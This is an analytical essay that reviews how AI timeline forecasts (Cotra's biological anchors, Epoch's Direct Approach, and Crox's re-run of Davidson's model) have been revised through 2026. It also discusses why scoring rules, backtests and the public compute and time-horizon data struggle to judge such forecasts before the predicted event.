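In 2020, Ajeya Cotra imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers would soon build the AI scientists. For example, if people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI researchers who made the work go ten times faster would cut that to one year.

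A model that automates only one field can be smaller, and Cotra thought it could learn programming mostly from short-horizon training. The lower bar therefore reduces both the model size and the horizon length in her formula. She lowered it because she decided that the first transformative models could do without the ability to learn complex new skills. She had found little evidence that models could learn such skills with less compute than she had assumed. A model that learned an unfamiliar video game within a few hours, after training on other games, would have changed her mind about the compute required.

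One reader objected that experiments need compute as well as researchers, so automating the researchers might speed up progress by much less than a factor of ten. The reader pointed out that the fast benchmark gains on Cotra's list had come from fairly simple techniques and a lot of compute. The objection is serious because Cotra's most important reason for revising her forecast depends on the size of that speed-up.

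The third reason lowers the requirement by a factor of about 32, if scaling up language models is enough. Her short-horizon hypothesis had an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds, while a language model gets a learning signal about once a second.

The last reason is cheaper compute. Cotra found that she had underestimated FLOP per dollar in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or almost ten, which is equivalent to about two and a half years on her original schedule. This correction now looks too large. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million, which is about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That falls between her original forecast for 2025, 4 × 10¹⁷, and the corrected one, almost 4 × 10¹⁸.

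Cotra came to expect a later date for two reasons. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into products such as personal assistants, and DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed that a model of a given size should train on more data. A reader found it odd that a more efficient way to train models should delay transformative AI. The Chinchilla result implies a later date if a transformative model has to be the size of a brain, as Cotra assumed, but an earlier date if the model only has to reach a certain prediction error.

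Cotra also suspected that she was biased against a large revision, because it would make her earlier work look less reasonable, and biased toward one, because most people around her already expected AI soon. By her own ranking, most of the ten-year change came from rethinking what transformative AI requires, and a smaller part came from observed capability.

### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra's later forecasts are mostly about narrower milestones. In an exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, her answer implied a 25% chance of reaching a milestone well short of transformative AI by 2028, and a median date of 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gave transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028 and a 9% to 11% chance by 2031 or 2032. She changed her mind less than this fivefold difference suggests, because the forecasts are for different milestones.

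In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, summarises her view that there might be about 12 months between automated AI research and AI too powerful to control. AI automating AI research is the same feedback loop that had led her to lower her bar in 2022.

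Her forecasts for 2026 show more clearly how she responds to evidence. On 14 January she predicted in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at just under five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December.

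After METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised her forecast for the end of the year to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she gave more weight to the task results behind it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a browser and a compiler, which are precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

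Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a similar surprise. Its author had expected models' time horizons to be about four times as long on large, easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, but the ratio now seemed to be about 20. They had also expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster.

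Observed capability drove these revisions, but Cotra's forecast for automating AI research hardly moved. In January she gave a 10% chance that it would happen by the end of 2026. She counts AI research as automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed high, but after seeing the new results she was convinced that it was about right. A model that programs well may still lack the judgement and creativity that research needs, and she thought full automation much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

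She also argued that very long tasks may not be much harder than moderately long ones. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project that would take one person a year usually consists of smaller jobs that a team can share. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. If long projects are easy to divide, her long-horizon hypothesis is less plausible, but it's still unclear how much training the managing copies would need.

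### Epoch and the AI Futures Project

Epoch AI revised its interactive version of the Direct Approach several times in 2023, mainly by changing assumptions. The largest change to the compute requirement allowed for the fact that the method gives an upper bound. Writing the requirement as a power of ten, the model now uses

**new exponent = 25 + (old exponent − 25) × 5/7**

A requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP falls by 2.7 orders of magnitude, to about 6 × 10³¹. Epoch AI reasoned that the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high. The choice of 5/7 is a judgement, and no experiment supports it over 4/7 or 6/7.

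In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for algorithmic progress from 1.6–4.5x a year to about 1.8–6x. It also raised its range for spending growth, after deciding to follow the trend for all significant training runs and not only the very largest. It gives the new range as 146% to 246% a year, which would multiply spending by 2.46 to 3.46. But the historical range it cites is only 26% to 151%, so it may mean that spending multiplies by 1.46 to 2.46. Actual growth of about 2.5x a year is close to the bottom of the first range of multipliers and just above the top of the second.

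The last published version gives a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The medians of 2036 and 2033 that Hadshar and Convergence Analysis obtained probably came from earlier versions. None of the main changes was a response to what GPT-4 or any other model could do. Epoch AI did account for the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived. It treated the arrival as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow, and counted the years that had passed without it at three levels of compute.

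The AI Futures Project's forecasts respond much more directly to capability, because its model sets the compute requirement from what current systems can do. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that only three months after the group published the model, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds estimates of AI's revenue and of how much AI speeds up work, and its dates are only slightly earlier. A model that depends on current measurements reflects surprises sooner, but it also reflects errors in those measurements, and METR's estimates had become very imprecise by then.

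### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

In 2025, Crox changed two parts of Davidson's model. He replaced its growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms with the faster rates Epoch had measured, and he lowered its compute requirement based on an estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already do.

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
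| Faster inputs only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The two changes together shorten the timeline by less than the sum of their separate effects, because each order of magnitude takes less time when effective compute grows faster. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but faster inputs account for only about half of the change. The rest depends on Crox's judgement about automation in 2024.

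That judgement is that systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox estimated that o1's training used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP with 2022 algorithms, partly by guessing the model's size from the price OpenAI charged. The next step uses Davidson's effective FLOP gap, which is four orders of magnitude between 20% and full automation. Davidson adds two more between 1% and 20%, for a total of six.

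At 2.5%, developers have already crossed a small part of this. If every doubling of the automated share between 1% and 20% takes the same increase in compute, the rest of the gap is

**6 − 2 × log(2.5) ÷ log(20) ≈ 5.4 orders of magnitude**

Multiplying 10²⁷ by 10^5.4 gives 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, close to Crox's new requirement of 2 × 10³². The original model required 10³⁶ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Crox's new figure.

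This number converts to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, assuming algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year. That is slightly below Cotra's genome median and above her short-horizon median, so a forecaster can get a date in the late 2020s without rejecting her original range of requirements.

The evidence for 2.5% is thin, and Crox acknowledges that the number is hard to support with data. He cites METR tests from 2024 in which models matched a good researcher working for 30 minutes on one set of tasks, and the best models scored as well as people who worked for about four hours on another. He also cites Epoch's interviews with AI researchers, who expected programming to account for most early automation but disagreed about when it would happen. None of this evidence measures the share of tasks automated. As a rough check, Crox calculates that 1% automation would be worth about $500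 a month to a researcher paid $500,000 a year, and guesses that researchers would pay at least that for AI tools.

The next table repeats the calculation with the other values Crox considered. It stretches or shrinks both parts of the gap in proportion.

| Share automated in late 2024 | Gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude | Gap of 6 | Gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 10³³ FLOP | 10³⁵ FLOP |
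| 2.5% | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 10% | 2 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10³² |

With the central gap, raising the automation estimate from 1% to 10% changes the requirement by one and a half orders of magnitude, or about a year and a half of growth at recent rates. Crox is therefore right that his result is fairly robust to that estimate. It is much less robust to the gap, which he took from Davidson. Davidson based the gap on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour varies with brain size, so biology still has some influence on the new date.

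A smaller gap delays full automation in Davidson's model, where the requirement is fixed. The Crox version fixes the starting point instead, so a smaller gap makes full automation come sooner.

Crox worked out three scenarios outside the interactive model, so that he could let growth slow down.

| Scenario | Automated in 2024 | Gap | Growth of inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | Continues at recent rates | 2026 |
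| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Slows modestly | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Slows sharply | 2035 |

His mean of 2030 is roughly the average of the three dates. The average is later than the central scenario's date because the conservative scenario's date is so much later than the other two.

The last stage of the forecast depends on the assumption that automated research speeds up AI progress. In Crox's updated run, the effective compute of the largest models rises by about ten orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029, mostly through better algorithms. The model has no delay between training a system and using it for research, which probably makes this acceleration too fast. Crox calculates that even without any help from earlier AI systems, developers would reach nearly full automation by about 2030, so the central date does not depend much on the acceleration.

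### Checking the re-run against 2025 and 2026

In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate over 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, over 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. He thought the 2025 figure was probably somewhat too high. It is also hard to check, because it covers tasks AI could readily automate, whether or not companies have automated them.

Evidence from 2025 is mixed. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a METR trial in which AI made software developers slower, but she did not expect this result to last. The trial measured the effect of the tools as people used them, and a company that reorganised its work around AI might have got more from the same models.

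Forecasts of AI companies' revenue are easier to check. Crox expected revenue to grow threefold to tenfold in 2025 in his central scenario, and around tenfold or more in his aggressive one. According to Planned Obsolescence, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.5 billion in December 2025, up from $4.5 billion or perhaps $6.4 billion a year earlier. That is roughly five to seven times as much, within the central scenario's range. Cotra had expected $17 billion. The aggressive scenario also had models saturating FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by about the end of 2025. They did not, since in January 2026 Cotra expected scores of only about 80% by December 2026.

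In 2026, Anthropic began publishing a number resembling the one Crox forecast. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If the two numbers measured the same thing, Crox's forecast for the end of 2025 would have been far too high, and his forecast for the end of 2026 would have come true four months early.

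The two numbers measure different things. Crox's share weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020 and counts those that AI could readily take over. Anthropic's number covers work at one company in 2026, including tasks nobody would have paid for in 2020. It includes work that Claude leads under human supervision, so people still contribute to it, but excludes work that a person leads while Claude does most of the programming. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

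The speed of the increase also suggests that the measures differ. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 20% takes 100 times as much effective compute, or almost two years of growth at 12x a year. Anthropic's number rose by more than that in six months, when effective compute would have grown about 3.5x. Either the gap at low levels of automation is much smaller than Davidson thought, or "leading" requires a level of reliability that models reached on many kinds of work at about the same time. The second seems more likely, and part of the increase may come from staff learning to delegate more to models they already had.

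Other measures give very different percentages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, while people still chose most of the projects and judged the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

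The 2026 evidence is compatible with Crox's figure of 20% and hard to reconcile with his aggressive scenario, in which AI automates all tasks by the end of the year. It can't distinguish 10% from 40% on Davidson's definition. Cotra's test, which is how much a company's progress would slow down without its researchers, would be clearer. In January 2026 she thought progress would almost stop, which is consistent with AI doing 10% of the tasks, since nobody would be left to do the other 90%.

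### Yudkowsky's prediction about the error

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that Cotra's forecast would turn out too late. As Astral Codex Ten summarises the argument, if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers working hard on new approaches would probably find a better one first, which would make a calculation based on existing methods irrelevant. An engineer could not have built an aeroplane at any price in 1900 but could have in 1920, and a steady rate of algorithmic progress doesn't describe that kind of change.

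The revisions since then support him on the direction. Cotra, Epoch, Crox and the AI Futures Project all moved their dates earlier. This support is limited because the new dates are still forecasts, and the forecasters read one another's work. Compute-based forecasts also don't always err in the same direction, since Moravec's 1978 forecast was far too early.

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an earlier date has held up less well. Alexander finds no sign of the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks trained with enormous compute, and their progress has mostly followed measurable trends. Alexander credits Yudkowsky anyway, because he reads the argument as saying that AI could arrive early either because deep learning succeeds quickly or because something replaces it. So far the first seems to be happening. But Cotra could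 have predicted this within her framework by assuming faster algorithmic progress, so it doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that the method was unsound.

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a new paradigm, but Alexander considers the change too small to count as one. Epoch's central estimate is a tenfold gain, which is an ordinary amount of algorithmic progress over two years. Still, Cotra was most wrong about the inputs that depend on researchers finding better methods. Yudkowsky was right that researchers would find ways around the compute requirements of existing methods, although the improvement came through many smaller steps.

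Kokotajlo recalls setting each of Cotra's parameters to the value he thought most likely and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters are probably starting from an intuition and choosing parameters to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Crox's re-run gives some support to both of them, because half of his revision came from measured growth rates that anyone can check and the other half came from a guess of 2.5%.

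## What a backtest can show before the target is reached

All we have observed about the compute requirement so far is that no training run has been large enough to meet it. Forecasters with very different beliefs about the requirement all expected this, so it gives little reason to prefer one of their forecasts over another.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

Statisticians grade probability forecasts with scoring rules. According to *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), a rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Grading by the distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because someone who believes an event has a 15% chance would expect the best score by saying 0%. The logarithmic score is proper and equals the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the difference between two forecasters' scores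 depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

Suppose that in 2020 one forecaster gave transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving by now and another gave it 15%. It has not arrived, an outcome to which they gave 99% and 85%. The evidence favours the first forecaster by

**0.99 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.16**

Someone who trusted both equally in 2020 should now put 54% on the first. If transformative AI had arrived, the evidence would have favored the second by 15 to 1, and they should put 94% on it. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 from non-events would take about 20 independent questions like this one, but there is only one arrival to forecast.

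Non-arrival so far is even weaker evidence against Cotra's 2020 model, which gave about a 5% chance of arrival by 2028 and so no more than that by October 2026. A forecaster certain of non-arrival by October 2026 would have given that outcome at most about 1.05 times the probability that Cotra's model did.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes scores for events that may not have happened by the grading date. These scores stay the same if the grader cuts every forecast off at that date, so what a forecaster says about later years doesn't affect them. In October 2026, medians of 2030, 2052 and 2100 therefore all count as "later than October 2026" and get the same score.

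The compute requirement has the same problem. Suppose again that developers have tried 10²⁹ effective FLOP without success. The table compares three bell curves for the logarithm of the requirement.

| Median requirement (FLOP) | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Probability given to failure up to 10²⁹ | Chance that the next order of magnitude is enough | Probability given to failure up to 10³³ |
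|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 1 | 84% | 41% | 0.1% |
| 10³³ | 4 | 84% | 8% | 50% |
| 10³⁸ | 4 | 99% | 1% | 89% |

The first two forecasters get exactly the same score, though one thinks transformative AI is probably within about an order of magnitude of current compute and the other thinks it is probably several orders of magnitude away. The third forecaster's median is eight orders of magnitude above the first's, but the third leads by a factor of only 1.17. If developers reached 10³³ FLOP without producing transformative AI, which would take about four years at the recent growth rate, the first forecast would be ruled out, but the third would still lead the second by less than a factor of two.

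### Scoring old forecasts against new ones

Reviewers often compare an old forecast with current ones because the event gives them so little to score. Alexander does this in Astral Codex Ten when he calls Cotra's conclusion "twenty years too late". He is judging it against the current discussion, in which he finds dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra's median of 2052 is 22 years later than a forecast of 2030, but only seven years later than one of 2045.

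Comparing one forecast with another measures how much the forecasters disagree, and the result can change even when the forecast being checked does not. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has not been reached yet. In 2020, a reviewer who took Cotra's 2050 as the standard would have called it about twenty years too early, while a reviewer who uses 2030 today would say it was off by one year.

The new forecasts are also not independent of the old one. Kokotajlo got a date of about 2030 by putting his own values into Cotra's model, and a forecaster who commented on Alexander's article cites Cotra's report as one of the main reasons for moving from around 2050 to around 2030. If current opinion comes partly from correcting the same family of models, its agreement with the 2030 date from Davidson's updated model is weak confirmation.

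Grading against later opinion would also reward the wrong behaviour, because forecasters would do best by guessing what their colleagues will think in six years. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) reports a related problem in simulations where the true distribution was known. Some scores handled unobserved events with weights calculated from the forecast being evaluated. In several simulations, these scores ranked the true forecast second, and in one case last. The paper's own scores, which don't depend on the forecast in this way, ranked it first every time. The parallel is loose because Alexander uses other people's forecasts, but both methods use a forecast in place of a missing outcome.

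### What Alexander can still claim

The inputs were wrong regardless of when transformative AI arrives. These errors support the claim that if the compute requirement is roughly what Cotra thought, developers will be able to afford it well before 2052, but they provide no evidence about whether the requirement is that size.

In the comments, one reader asked how Davidson's 2043 could count as a failure when Epoch's forecast of the 2040s counted as undecided. The commenter who had drawn up that list answered that Davidson's date depends on a rate of algorithmic progress now known to be wrong, but agreed that treating the two forecasts differently was a judgement call. Another reader noted that Cotra's date of 2053 hasn't come yet either. The reply was that Cotra had also predicted the path to that date, and the path was wrong. That is a fair criticism of the model, but it doesn't show whether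 the date is wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, offers a different defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that people point out but still finds the method useful. On his reading, a reviewer who scores the median is testing the method on something it was never good for. This is a reasonable way to use the report, but it makes the report harder to test. If the claim is that transformative AI will probably arrive by some late date, early arrival would confirm it, but nothing before that date could refute it. Cotra also published a probability for each year, and reviewers can check those probabilities once the years have passed.

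Other critics think Alexander is too kind. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests in the comments that social pressure may have largely determined Cotra's conclusion in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. In that case Alexander can't say that correcting one parameter would have fixed the forecast, because she would have changed others too.

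Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust this parameter because she had essentially one study to work from. Ngo pointed to her 2022 revision, which lists several ways to get an earlier date without changing the rate of algorithmic progress. Ngo is right that she had other choices, but this doesn't show that pressure influenced them. He acknowledges that his hypothesis is hard to falsify.

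### Right dates for wrong reasons

Even an arrival on the predicted date might not vindicate a model. In the toy calculation with a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and algorithms improving 1.3x a year, transformative AI becomes affordable in 2040. Suppose algorithms actually improve 3x a year, everything else goes as predicted, and transformative AI first becomes affordable in 2040. Effective compute that year would be

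**4.6 × 10³⁰ × 3²⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP**

The true requirement would then be about seven orders of magnitude higher than the model assumed. The date would be exactly right because two large errors had cancelled out, much as Moravec's neglect of training partly offset his decision to wait for cheap hardware.

Alexander describes a milder cancellation, in which the highest and lowest anchors roughly balance. A forecaster who keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days therefore gets almost the same date. He isn't sure whether this shows that averaging worked as intended or was just good luck. One critic compares it to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, allowing a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends all work and a 10% chance that aliens bring limitless technology. The extremes cancel, but they are a good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast. The comparison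 is exaggerated, since there is a real argument for the evolution anchor as an upper bound, but a stable average is still little evidence that the numbers in the middle are sound.

### Choosing the questions afterwards

Reviewers who can't yet score a forecast's main prediction usually look for smaller predictions that have come true or failed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how this goes wrong. The paper covers tests of AI forecasters, but the same mistakes are possible when testing human forecasters.

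One mistake is to grade only the questions that already have an answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and wants to grade the reply. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. In one published test set, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew the grading date.

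In 2026, the question of whether transformative AI will arrive by 2052 could resolve as yes but not as no. A reviewer who collects settled questions with distant deadlines will find only the events that came early, which makes forecasters who expected fast progress look more accurate than they are. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer can be checked at the time of grading. The question of whether any developer spent $1 billion on a training run by 2025 meets this requirement.

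Writing the questions afterwards creates another bias, because news reports rarely mention things that didn't happen. On one set of questions generated from news articles, even weak classifiers got over 80% right. Someone looking back in 2026 at AI forecasts will naturally think of chat assistants and programming tools. They may forget that Cotra's list of jobs for short-horizon training also included gluing and tying knots, or that Moravec expected household robots with the abilities of mice by 2020.

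Yudkowsky's view of reasoning models shows why it matters what a forecaster wrote down. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, he says that run-time compute and reinforcement learning on chains of thought were exactly what he had in mind when he criticised Cotra's model. He had discussed them privately in the 2010s but left them out of his critique, partly to avoid drawing attention to them. In print, he said only that researchers would find an approach that used computing power in a different way. Many other inventions would have fit that description just as well, though he may well have foreseen reasoning models.

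*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* argues that forecasters can claim credit only if their forecasts were recorded in advance, clear enough that people agree on the result, numerical, and numerous enough to rule out a fluke. Yudkowsky said publicly that Cotra's dates were too late, which meets the first condition. But he gave no probability distribution, so even an arrival before those dates would show only that he had the direction right.

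### Changing targets and a single history

Comparing dates also assumes that the forecasters mean the same event. The dates Alexander compares with Cotra's are mostly for artificial general intelligence rather than transformative AI. Some people in his comments section think general intelligence already exists, and others think it is too vague to forecast. One reader prefers Cotra's forecast to current opinion because she at least specified what she was forecasting. If a system did all remote office work in 2032 but economic growth rose only to 6%, a forecast of general intelligence for 2032 could be right even though the transformation Cotra described had not yet happened.

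A backtest also compares a forecast with only one course of events. A commenter argues that AI investment depended heavily on the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant. OpenAI might never have released it, or the public might have ignored it, as it ignored similar products from Meta. Nvidia's share price has risen more than tenfold since 2022, and the commenter thinks few forecasters could reasonably have expected so much investment. On this view, the fact that forecasters moved their dates earlier in response to the boom doesn't show that the 2020 forecast was unreasonable, especially since it gave a 10% chance by 2031. One reply is that Cotra nevertheless predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly. She may have understood the economics better than others or may have been lucky, and we can't tell which from a single history.

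Because there is only one history to test against, many correct predictions can also amount to only a few independent successes. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who picks a winner for the next US presidential election and makes every other political forecast depend on that guess. The results are excellent half the time and terrible the other half, so this forecaster is more likely to top a ranking than a careful one. Spending, algorithmic research and benchmark scores all rose during the same investment boom, so someone who predicted the boom in 2020 would have got dozens of predictions right, most of them for the same reason.

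### An audit of the public evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data could not support his planned analysis. He assembled a record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and checked which had both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

| Type of system | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
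|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

In the sample, 19 of the 27 closed models (those whose parameters the public cannot download) have no compute figure, including every closed model from 2026. Researchers who fit a curve to the seven complete cases are therefore extrapolating from older models to newer ones whose developers have stopped disclosing compute.

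The record also depends heavily on one organisation. Of 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. Costa worries that the 52 results share any faults in the one set of tasks behind them, so they can't confirm one another as separate experiments would. He doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its own limitations helped him do the audit.

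METR's move to a new set of tasks illustrates the risk. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both sets and found a slope of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that a doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones. Changing the tasks would make the trend look about 20% steeper (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) with no change in the models. Seven models are too few to estimate the difference precisely, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

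The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa is still inviting comments on it. He chose the systems partly because they had the records he needed, so the percentages describe his sample rather than the whole field. A different method can produce more data, though Whitfill and colleagues reached 30 data points only by inferring most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. Costa also acknowledges that private records may be much fuller. His best-supported finding is that compute figures for closed models are lacking, since Epoch has also had trouble estimating them.

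### Tests that would discriminate

A useful test needs an outcome whose probability differs greatly between rival hypotheses. Suppose the test is whether a model trained mostly on short tasks, with 10³¹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, can learn an unfamiliar technical field over a subjective month as well as a graduate student. To use invented numbers, a supporter of the short-horizon hypothesis might put the probability of success at 60%, and a supporter of the long-horizon hypothesis at 10%. Success would then favour the short-horizon hypothesis by 6 to 1, and failure would favour the long-horizon hypothesis by 2.25 to 1. Either result would be far more informative than non-arrival, for which the ratio is 1.16 to 1.

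Forecasters would have to publish their probabilities, the exact test and its scoring rule before anyone trained the model. Costa similarly asks for backtests whose data and scoring rules are fixed in advance. Tying predictions to an amount of compute instead of a year would also help. A prediction for 2030 can fail because investment slowed or because the requirement was higher than expected. If the prediction is for a model trained with a stated amount of compute, slow investment only delays the test.

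Benchmark forecasts are a weaker substitute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher FrontierMath scores than people who expected it later. But as Epoch AI points out, people who expect human-level AI later don't necessarily expect slow benchmark progress. They may expect scores to rise quickly and still think the benchmarks leave out most of what a transformative system must do.

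Controlled training suites could test the requirement more directly. In a suite, such as Costa's example, Pythia, researchers train a family of language models on the same data in the same order and save copies throughout training, so they know what differs between any two models. To test Cotra's horizon hypotheses, researchers could vary the share of long tasks in training, then give the models tasks longer than any they had seen. Under her scaling rule, a model with ten times as many parameters should need about six times as many data points. If the number of long examples needed rose much more slowly than that, the longer-horizon hypotheses would lose support. These experiments would be practical only at sizes far below the largest models, so researchers would still have to extrapolate, but they would know which relationship they were extrapolating.

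The quickest improvement would be for METR or another group to run the time-horizon tasks on the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample, whose compute is already known. This would raise the number of complete cases from seven to 42. Most of these models are probably well behind the best closed ones, so developers would also need to disclose compute for their newest systems, ideally with pre-training and reinforcement learning listed separately. Compute figures for the 19 closed models that lack them would bring the total to 61 of the 62.
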